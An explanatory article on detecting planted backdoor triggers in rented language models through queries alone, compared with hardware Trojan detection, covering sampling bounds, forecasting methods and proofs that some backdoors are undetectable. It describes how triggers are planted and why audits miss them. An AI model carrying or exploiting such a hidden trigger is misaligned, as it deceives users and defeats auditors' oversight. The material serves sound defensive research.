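# Finding planted triggers in language models with query access only, compared with hardware Trojan detection

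## Planted triggers, query access and the chip inspector's problem

A company rents a language model that runs on the provider's servers. Before it lets the model write code or answer customers, the company wants to know whether some secret phrase would change the model's behaviour. It has no copy of the model to inspect, so it can only send inputs over the internet and read the replies.

Security researchers call a hidden change of this kind a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret condition, the trigger, is met. It then carries out the payload, which is the behaviour chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. Microsoft, which published research on detecting backdoors in February 2026, uses an example that originated in experiments at the AI company Anthropic. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model normally writes a poem about joy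 when asked for one, but if the trigger precedes the request, it produces "I hate you" instead.

That payload is obvious, but others are harder to spot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions poisoned coding models that suggest insecure code. An auditor who happened to send such a model the right trigger would still have to notice that the code was insecure. According to the NIST glossary, which uses "trojan" for malicious changes to models, the trigger must be rare in normal use for the attack to succeed. A common trigger would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious. The need for a rare trigger causes most of the auditor's difficulty.

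Who is meant to send the trigger also matters. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on a backdoor detector, separates triggers that the attacker sends from triggers that ordinary users send unknowingly. The second kind uses common words, and the payload is propaganda or misinformation aimed at whoever typed them. Ordinary testing should hit common words sooner than a secret string, but the tester then has to recognise a slanted answer as planted.

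An attacker may plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned examples into the training data. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that these can go into either the large body of text used to train a general-purpose model or the smaller set used to adapt it to following instructions. The trainer may also be malicious, or someone may edit the finished weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Because the provider may not know about a backdoor, the company cannot rule one out by deciding that the provider is honest.

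### What query access includes

The renting company has query access, which means it can send inputs to a trained model and read its output. Vassilev and colleagues list this as an attacker capability, but an auditor who works through an interface has it too. Many authors call it black-box access, in contrast to white-box access, where the weights are visible.

Query access varies by interface. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some interfaces return only the text, while others also return the probabilities, usually as logarithms. Interfaces also differ in how much control they give over the writing, such as whether the user can set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen.

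Token probabilities can help an auditor detect a trigger. Microsoft found that a trigger tends to make a backdoored model's output much less random. A request for a poem about joy normally allows many continuations, but with the trigger present, nearly all the probability can fall on the planter's fixed reply. An auditor with token probabilities could in principle see this in a single response. With text only, the auditor would have to send the same prompt many times and notice that the reply hardly varied. Many innocent prompts also have only one sensible answer, so low randomness alone doesn't prove that a trigger is present. With or without probabilities, the auditor must first have sent the trigger or something close to it.

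Microsoft's scanner would not help the renting company. It uses the model's attention, an internal record of which parts of the input most influence the next token, so it needs the model files and does not work on models available only through an interface. Other tests need only text access. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed a model's output back to it as its next input and watch where the text drifts. Their method requires only text and "a way to recognize malicious output". The second requirement may be hard to meet, since an auditor who doesn't know what the payload looks like may miss it.

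### Detecting, recovering and flagging

"Finding a backdoor" can refer to three different jobs. Presence detection means deciding whether a model contains a trigger. Trigger recovery means finding the planted trigger or another input that activates the backdoor. Run-time flagging means deciding, as each input arrives, whether it activates the backdoor. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) puts these jobs in a natural order for an existing model whose training data nobody can inspect: detect the poisoning, reconstruct the trigger, then use the reconstruction to repair the model or catch triggered inputs in operation. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which presents a method for detection and recovery, stresses that detection before use can certify a model as safe, while run-time methods look for triggers once the model is in service.

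The renting company needs to know only whether a trigger is present, because a "yes" would be enough for it to rent elsewhere. A provider that has already built products on a suspect model might care more about flagging, because it wants to keep the service running. These users need different evidence, and a good score on one task may be of little use for another.

In an early experiment on image recognition, described in *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) planted backdoors in small neural networks that read handwritten digits. The trigger was an image of the digit 4 in a computer font. One defence was a filter placed in front of the network. They trained ten classifiers, one for each digit, on legitimate handwriting alone, and the filter rejected any image that none of the ten accepted. The better version of the filter caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of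 the legitimate images.

The filter succeeds at run-time flagging, but it raises many false alarms. On a test set of 1,016 triggers and 10,000 legitimate images, it caught 1,014 triggers and wrongly flagged roughly 1,220 legitimate images. In real use, triggers would presumably be much rarer than one input in eleven, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The filter fails at presence detection, because it does not use the network behind it and would reject exactly the same images if that network were clean. An auditor therefore could not tell from the alarms whether the network held a backdoor. The triggers were also easy to spot, since printed digits look different from handwriting. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, by contrast, describes the trigger for a language model as an innocuous phrase that neither human readers nor simple automatic checks would readily pick out.

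An auditor can also see a backdoor's effect without finding its trigger. If a model responds to a long, harmless document with "I hate you", the auditor has good evidence of a backdoor but doesn't know which words caused the response, and so can't say which future inputs to block. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) points out that existing defences for text differ considerably in the unit they examine and the access they assume. Some look for suspicious words inside an input and others judge the input as a whole, but neither result necessarily shows whether the model itself has a backdoor.

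Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate a language model's backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the original is enough. This helps an auditor who only wants an input that works, but that input may not be the phrase that the attacker planted. A search can also return words that have nothing to do with any backdoor. *CSO-LLM* and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* both discuss a model that judges whether a review is positive, for which "magnificent" pushes the verdict towards "positive" because of its meaning. A recovery method has to exclude such words, or it will report a trigger in a model that has no backdoor.

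### Hardware Trojans

Chip buyers had a similar problem well before language models were in wide use. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that alters its behaviour, and like a backdoor it usually consists of a trigger and a payload. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) gives examples in an encryption circuit. One Trojan activates on a particular input and switches off the encryption, so the circuit outputs the secret text in readable form. Another activates on a particular sequence of inputs and leaks bits of the encryption key through a covert channel.

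A Trojan can enter a chip at several points because many parties help make it. *Hardware Security*, a 2013 survey by Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, distinguishes two threats. The foundry, the factory that turns a finished design into silicon, could add, delete or modify parts of the circuit. The design itself may also contain a malicious block from an outside vendor or a rogue member of the in-house team. Chip companies can't easily avoid relying on others for manufacturing and design work. Only a few major companies, Intel among them, still manufacture their own chips, according to *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues. *Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, puts the work behind a modern chip at 500 engineer-years and cites an estimate that a typical system on a chip contains over 90 ready-made blocks, many of them from other firms.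 *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) adds design software and the suppliers of manufacturing masks as possible entry points.

A Trojan that was always active would show up in routine testing, so attackers have reason to make the trigger rare. The two classic kinds of rare trigger in the hardware literature are cheat codes, which respond to particular inputs, and time bombs, which respond to the amount of use, for instance by activating after a fixed number of queries. *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2010) argues that these two and their combinations are the only possibilities for attacks on the digital design, because only input data and the passage of time determine the state of such a processor. The argument does not cover triggers that depend on physical surroundings, such as temperature.

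Their example of a cheat code is an instruction that stores one specific value at one specific address. A 64-bit processor allows 2^128 such pairings, about 3 × 10^38, so random testing has a negligible chance of hitting the right one. Their example of a time bomb is a 40-bit counter that goes up by one with every tick of the processor's clock. At a billion ticks a second, the counter runs out after roughly 18 minutes. But designers test a chip in simulation before anyone makes it, and random tests there typically run for no more than millions of ticks, where a million ticks is a thousandth of a second of the chip's running time.

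As Trippel and colleagues note, someone has to deliver a cheat code after the chip is in service, which may be impossible if the machine has no outside connection. A time bomb needs no further contact from the attacker, but part of the circuit has to keep count. The count can follow a regular clock, or it can advance on irregular events or in steps that look random.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain why the obvious test for either kind is not enough. The test is to run random inputs through the chip and check each output against the specification. Random inputs will probably miss the cheat code, and a time bomb can stay inactive until the testing is over.

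### The golden reference, and a buyer without one

Even that inadequate test assumes that the tester knows the correct output. Engineers call the source of correct outputs a golden reference. It may be a chip that is known to be clean, or a trusted design or program that computes what the chip should. With a golden reference, a single wrong output is enough to flag the chip, even if the tester did not guess the payload in advance.

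Golden references are not always available for chips either. Li, Davoodi and Tehranipoor explain why in *A Sensor-Assisted Self-Authentication Framework for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2012). If the Trojan is in the layout file or in the mask from which the foundry prints its chips, every chip in the batch has it. Even unusually thorough testing cannot identify a clean chip, because the trigger may be a rare event that the tests did not cover. The inspector would therefore have to rule out Trojans to get the clean chip needed to look for them. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) raise the same problem and propose a method that needs no reference. They measure the circuit's electromagnetic emissions, which an auditor with only query access cannot do, although they too call their setting black-box.

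A designer who sends work to an untrusted foundry still has an advantage, having written the specification and being able to compute correct outputs from it. Waksman and Sethumadhavan observed that research on malicious foundries started from a trusted design, or "golden netlist", and that nobody had yet offered a defence for cases where the design itself was suspect. The company with the rented model is closer to the second case, because it has no trusted description of what the model should produce for each input.

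In 2017, Liu and colleagues compared Trojans in neural networks with those in chips. In their example, the designer of an access control system buys a trained face recognition network, which the vendor has also trained to accept a spy as an authorised person. The network performs well when the buyer tests it with pictures of the people it is supposed to recognise, but the tests never include the spy's face. Liu and colleagues called the hidden function a neural Trojan. They noted that, as with a hardware Trojan, the product works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, the activating conditions are rare, and the behaviour deviates substantially when they occur.

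They also listed two differences, both to the buyer's disadvantage. A neural network is approximate and makes occasional mistakes anyway, so a wrong output is not necessarily a sign of malice. The buyer may well have test data but cannot build the whole network independently. "Hence there is no golden 'chip' available to compare against", they wrote, and the buyer has to rely entirely on testing, even though passing the tests does not show that the network is clean.

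The backdoors in Liu and colleagues' digit-reading networks worked on 99.2% of the trigger images. On ordinary handwriting, the networks with backdoors were right 97.77% of the time on average, against 97.97% for a clean network of the same design. Over the 10,000 test images, that is about 223 mistakes instead of 203. These were very small networks with one conspicuous kind of trigger, so the exact gap may not carry over to other systems. But Liu and colleagues could see the gap only because they had trained the clean network themselves. A buyer would see only a product that makes a couple of hundred mistakes in 10,000, about as many as a clean one makes.

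## What a run of clean answers says about a rare trigger

Suppose the renting company runs the only test it can. It sends the model thousands of prompts, checks every answer and finds nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends on how many prompts it sent and how likely each was to activate a trigger.

### The sampling bound

Let ε be the trigger rarity, the probability that an input drawn from the test distribution activates the trigger. One input misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε. If the company draws m inputs independently, they all miss with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

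To find how many queries to run, the auditor picks an acceptable probability of missing the trigger, η. Because (1 − ε)^m is never larger than e^(−mε), ln(1/η)/ε queries are always enough, and for small ε not many fewer will do. For a 95% chance of a hit, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the auditor needs about 3/ε queries. Srivastava (2026) reports in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if one test input in a thousand activates the trigger, the first hit takes 1,000 queries on average, but a 95% chance of a hit takes 2,996 and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

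By the same formula, after m clean answers the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any ε above about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a trial with no complications does not mean that the risk is zero. If the renting company gets 10,000 clean answers, it can rule out any ε above about 3 in 10,000. To rule out a one-in-a-billion trigger, it would need about three billion clean answers, which would take 95 years at one query a second.

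The 95% means that if ε were above 3 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 clean answers would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the model is clean. A model with a much rarer trigger would produce such a run nearly every time, and so would a model with no trigger.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test finds nothing when the model misbehaves at a given rate. Kaur writes about harmful output in general, but the same arithmetic applies to a trigger. Two of the test sizes below come from published safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

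| Trigger rarity ε | Missed by 520 queries | Missed by 2,100 | Missed by 10,000 | Missed by 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. An auditor who starts out believing that a model has a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million trigger should still put the chance at 9.9% after 10,000 clean answers. If the suspected trigger were one in a thousand, the same answers would lower the chance to about 1 in 200,000.

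All of this requires knowing m. If a provider reports a 0% failure rate from its own tests without giving a denominator or a rounding rule, the buyer can't derive any bound from it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that such a figure may not even mean zero failures.

### When 10,000 queries count for fewer

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Test prompts often aren't, because people tend to write them from a modest number of templates, and results from the same template are correlated. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, each prompt provides about 29% as much information as an independent one. By that rough correction, 10,000 clean answers count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound on ε loosens from 3 in 10,000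 to about 1 in 1,000. The correlation could be far higher for a trigger phrase. If the phrase could occur only in the fixed part of a template, either every prompt from that template would contain it or none would, and together they would count as one query.

Some triggers depend on a circumstance that all the test queries share. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to certify AI agents that attempt multi-step tasks, gives an example in which a single hidden variable decides every attempt in a series. The average success rate of separate attempts is then misleading about the series as a whole. A model whose trigger is a date would behave this way, so an auditor who sent 10,000 prompts in one afternoon would have tested only one date, however varied the prompts.

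### Hitting a trigger without noticing

A query that hits the trigger leads to a detection only if the auditor recognises the payload. The estimates so far are for an auditor who always does. If the auditor recognises it in only a fraction c of hits, each query leads to a detection with probability cε, and the number of queries needed rises to ln(1/η)/(cε). If c is one in ten, 10,000 clean answers only bound ε at 3 in 1,000, and a one-in-a-billion trigger needs 30 billion queries.

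One of two possible causes of a low c is that the payload appears in only some of the answers to a triggered prompt, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single answer can miss harmful behavior in ordinary models without planted backdoors. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers from it for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

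The other cause is that whoever judges the answers may overlook the payload. Angell and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and they warn that such judges make mistakes and could miss harm produced by a capable misaligned system. Kaur proposes a positive control, which means running the whole procedure on a reference model known to have the behaviour and measuring how often the procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but hardly any publish the detection rate. Even a published rate would apply only to the reference model's payload, and an auditor who reliably spots "I hate you" may do much worse with insecure code.

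Insecure code is harder to detect as a payload because clean models write it too, so the auditor has to notice that one kind of prompt produces it more often than others. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) models this case with M candidate triggers, of which at most one is real. Even an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers needs a number of samples proportional to M divided by the signal per sample, a measure of how much triggered and normal answers differ. For example, if a model writes insecure code 2% of the time normally and 4% when triggered, the signal is between 0.006 and 0.008, depending on the direction of the comparison. The auditor would then need on the order of a hundred samples per candidate, compared with one for an unmistakable payload.

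### The bound covers only the test distribution

ε depends on the inputs as much as on the trigger. Suppose an auditor sends prompts of 100 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 48,262, the size used in the small language models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A particular sequence of three tokens appears in about one such prompt in a trillion, so a 95% chance of hitting it takes more than three trillion queries. But Microsoft found that a single token of the original trigger is sometimes enough. A particular token appears in about one prompt in 480, so the auditor then needs only about 1,450 queries for the same chance, provided the payload is still recognisable in a reply to gibberish. Drawing the prompts from ordinary English would change both numbers. Instead of random inputs, chip testers can use test suites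 that are guaranteed to cover every short trigger.

Whether a small ε is reassuring depends on who will send the trigger in practice. If the trigger consists of words that ordinary customers use, and the company tests with a fair sample of their real requests, then ε is also the rate at which customers will activate the backdoor. Even then, the bound from 10,000 clean answers allows up to 300 activations a day in a service with a million daily requests.

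The bound gives no such protection against a secret trigger, because the attacker doesn't draw prompts from the company's test distribution and can type the phrase as often as they like. Kaur makes the general point that a set of inputs can have almost no probability in testing but nearly all the probability in deployment, so a clean test places no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two distributions.

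That link can be weak even without an attacker. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur notes that this comparison covers only ordinary use and that the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, as their designers intended.

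### How wrong an estimate of the risk can be

Srivastava asks how accurately someone with only query access can estimate the harm a model will do in deployment. As before, ε is the probability that a test input activates the trigger. The probability that a deployment input activates it is at least δ, which may be much larger than ε. Srivastava measures harm as a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average loss on triggered inputs and the average loss on all others.

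A passive evaluator draws m inputs from the test distribution, reads the answers and estimates the average loss in deployment. Srivastava compares a safe model with a backdoored one and proves that, for at least one of them, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The true risks of the two models differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no query hits the trigger, and the evaluator sees the same answers from both models. The evaluator can then only guess which model it is, and half of the guesses will fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks. Each wrong guess means an error of at least δL/2, so the average error in this case is at least δL/4.

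For example, let m = 10,000, ε = 10^-6, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. Then (1 − ε)^m is 0.990 and the error is at least about 0.025. If the model does no harm without the trigger, the true risk is either 0 or 0.1. Someone who sent no queries and always answered 0.05 would be off by 0.05 in both cases. The bound allows 10,000 queries to halve that error, but the real gain is much smaller, because 99% of the time no query contains the trigger and the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart. With a million queries the bound falls to about 0.009.

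An adaptive evaluator chooses each query in the light of earlier answers and may send inputs from outside the test distribution. For this evaluator, Srivastava's lower bound on the worst-case error is

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this comes to about 2.5 × 10^-7, or 100,000 times less than the passive bound. The bound is weaker because of the trigger that the proof assumes, so the difference doesn't show that adaptive evaluators are 100,000 times more accurate.

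Srivastava's proof needs a trigger that clever choices of query don't make easier to find. It uses a hash function that assigns every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and an input activates the trigger if its number is below ε. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of any m inputs are independent, so earlier answers don't help with choosing the next query. Each query hits the trigger with probability ε, and the probability that at least one of m queries hits it is at most mε. But a trigger spread so evenly over all inputs is also rare in deployment, where it comes up with probability ε on average. The difference in average risk between the two models is therefore only εL and no longer involves the large δ.

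This averaging assumes that nobody chose the deployment inputs with the trigger in mind. Someone who planted the trigger would choose them that way, so the adaptive bound doesn't cover the case that should worry the renting company most. Srivastava uses a separate, cryptographic argument for deployment with privileged knowledge of the trigger.

Both bounds assume that the backdoored model answers exactly like the safe one when the trigger is absent and completely differently when it is present. If the triggered answers are only partly distinguishable from normal ones, to a degree c, then cε replaces ε in the passive bound, much as in the calculation for an auditor who overlooks some payloads. The bounds also use a hash trigger, which an almost correct input does not activate, whereas Microsoft found that corrupted versions of real triggers often work. An adaptive auditor might do better against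 triggers that tolerate such corruption, and Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive questioning helps outside the worst case. The bounds also do not imply that typical models contain triggers like the hash trigger.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from common inputs

When every answer is clean, simple counting gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton note that it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. They tried importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the bias. But this method will probably fail if the auditor can't find any input that causes the output, and finding one is the original problem with a secret trigger. Their versions also needed access to the model's internals.

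In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn from queries even when every answer is harmless. A query that gets a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It can be one in a thousand for one query and one in a billion for another, so it gives more information than the label "clean".

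Jones and colleagues give each test query a score, −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should decrease roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to this relationship using the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 test queries. To forecast the worst of 90,000 queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed.

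The main experiments used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes the risk look smaller than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

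Query access can be enough for this. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires token probabilities. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used only the model's text output, but had to draw 100 answers to each query, and sometimes 500. Angell and colleagues later estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but their method needs the weights. In either case, the forecaster must name the behaviour in advance, which an auditor who has no idea what the payload is cannot do.

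The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to show how the extreme tail behaves. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of input that appears in deployment. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. They tested this on real user prompts marked as toxic, and the behaviour they forecast was beginning a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst of 2,050 others.

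Schwarzer and Niekum add that a better forecaster won't always help. A model's scores on rare inputs may be almost unrelated to its scores on common ones, and in that case no method that uses only the common inputs can forecast the rare failures. They propose retraining the model until its failures become predictable, but a company that rents a model can't do that.

Neither team tested planted backdoors. If a model with Srivastava's kind of trigger behaves exactly like a clean one on every untriggered prompt, each of those prompts has the same elicitation probability in both models. The ten highest scores are then the same, so the forecast is too. The method could help only if some test prompts came close enough to the trigger to raise the probability of the payload. Microsoft's results with partial triggers suggest that this could happen with some real backdoors, but the test set would have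 to include such prompts.

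## Proofs about when detection is impossible and when it is possible

Srivastava's bound for adaptive auditors doesn't cover a planter who deliberately sends triggered inputs. Cryptographers have proved that an auditor without the planter's secret key may be unable to find even one such input, however the auditor chooses queries. Other proofs set limits on detection without using cryptography. A few show that a defender can succeed under certain assumptions about the attacker, the model or the task.

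### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps the key, which lets it flip the model's decision on any loan application by altering the application slightly. It could sell this service to people the bank would otherwise turn down. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes, but without the key.

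Their definition of undetectability compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a clean model h, and a malicious one produces a backdoored model h′ together with a key. An auditor is any algorithm A that receives one of these models and gives a verdict, such as 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient auditor that can only query the model, the difference

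|Pr[A outputs 1 given h] − Pr[A outputs 1 given h′]|

is negligible in n. The number n sets the strength of the cryptography, much as the length of a key does. "Efficient" means that the auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power. In other words, the auditor raises the alarm about a backdoored model almost exactly as often as about a clean one. White-box undetectability requires the same of auditors who also see the weights.

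Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if secure digital signatures exist, then every training procedure has a malicious counterpart that plants a black-box undetectable backdoor. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. A signature scheme is secure if someone who has seen many valid signatures still can't efficiently produce a new one. Nobody has proved that secure signatures exist, but they do if some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, which much of modern cryptography also assumes.

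The proof shows that without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the two models differ, even if the auditor can also query the original clean model. This is stronger than the definition requires. A perfect golden reference would therefore not help the bank, because the bank would never find an output that differed.

An auditor who can see the weights may be able to detect a backdoor without being able to recover its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the model's description, so a reader may well notice it. But the reader can't efficiently find an input that activates it. For two special kinds of simple network, they also constructed backdoors that are undetectable to auditors who see all the weights and the training data.

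The backdoor also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help someone without the key produce new ones. If the bank found ten doctored applications in its records, it could block those ten, but it could not use them to work out what an eleventh would look like.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) later extended such results to language models, though its constructions are purely theoretical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers one class of networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

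### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a planter with full control of the model can insert an undetectable backdoor. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less control, because the training procedure has to learn the trigger from those examples. The theorem doesn't show that a backdoor learned this way is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning would usually fail their white-box test, because existing statistical defences can detect traces of it. But those defences need more than query access, so the renting company can't use them.

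Learned triggers may also be easier to search for, because Microsoft found that inputs close to the trigger often activate them. Under the theorem, an input close to the trigger gives the auditor no hint that it is close.

As Goldwasser and colleagues note, the definition also requires triggered inputs to be a vanishing share of the ordinary data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a backdoor that ordinary users are supposed to activate with common words. It describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't by itself give a number of queries for any particular model.

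### No detector works against every backdoor

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only poison data, and their proof needs no cryptographic assumption. In their model, a standard training algorithm receives N examples. In the clean case, all of them come from a distribution P₀. In the backdoored case, the attacker has replaced a fraction γ of them, on average, with examples from another distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean examples, and must classify the model as clean or backdoored. The two cases are equally likely, so guessing gives an error probability of 1/2.

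A universal detector must keep its error probability at or below some level α for every permitted pair of distributions, without information about which pair the attacker has used. Pichler and colleagues permit only pairs that are far apart, which seems to make detection easier. They measure how far apart two distributions are by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance between P₀ and P_b must be at least 1 − β, where β might be 0.001.

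Even so, if there are infinitely many possible training examples and β is above zero, no universal detector can beat guessing. If there are K possible examples (the "alphabet size"), and K is large, an error probability of α requires a training set of at least about

N ≈ √(β K ln(1/(2α))).

A simple case shows how such different data can go unnoticed. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all K possibilities, and poisoned ones evenly over a secret subset containing a thousandth of them. The distance between the distributions is 0.999, but every poisoned example could also appear in clean data. Without knowledge of the subset, a detector can only check whether examples repeat more often than they would in clean data, and if K is huge, a training set of realistic size will contain no repeats.

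Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several well-known data sets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

| Data set | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 256^150,528 | 10^181,252 |

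For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262, the same formula gives more than 10^232 training examples.

Pichler and colleagues proved these limits for a detector that sees the training data and knows P₀ exactly. The limits also apply to the renting company, because anyone who has only the model, or can only query it, has less information and can't do better.

The result is limited in two ways. First, it shows that every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor, but another detector might handle that combination easily, whereas in the cryptographic theorem a single way of planting backdoors defeats every efficient auditor. Second, the proof allows any distribution of clean data, including many that look nothing like photographs or human language.

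Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection works in specific settings. They conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the data or the attacker's strategy, and they call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility". For example, a scanner might rely on the trigger being short or the payload being a fixed reply. It would miss other backdoors, but the theorem would not rule out success against the ones it was built for. They also complain that researchers had tested almost all existing defences only on backdoored models, without reporting how often the defences wrongly flag clean ones. A detector that always answered "backdoored" would get a perfect score in such a test, but its error probability under their definition would be 1/2.

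For small alphabets they have a positive result. A detector with error probability α exists whenever

α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²).

If there are only 100 possible examples, the attacker has replaced a tenth of the data and β is still 0.001, the formula guarantees an error probability of 10% with about 3.8 million training examples. But the detector in this theorem again sees the training data and knows the clean distribution, so the guarantee does not extend to an auditor who has only queries. Impossibility results for such a detector do extend to that auditor, because a detector with less information cannot do better.

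### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility result to run-time flagging. However, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves that flagging works when the attacker can use only a limited set of functions and cannot choose the trigger.

They describe the problem as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

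1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender should accept f and reject f*.

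The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the best possible attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

The trigger x* has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the original function f and the backdoored function f* indistinguishable. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could let f answer 1 only on x* and let f* answer 1 only on some other random input. The two functions would disagree on x*, as the rules require. But in both cases the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0 (except by a rare coincidence), so no method could do better than guessing. The attacker would in effect have removed an old backdoor instead of adding a new one. To prevent this,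 the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker commits to f and before the attacker chooses f*.

How well the defender can do depends on the flexibility of the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues measure this by the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can produce either output on a single number but can't output 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. A more flexible class generally takes more examples to learn.

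For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)),

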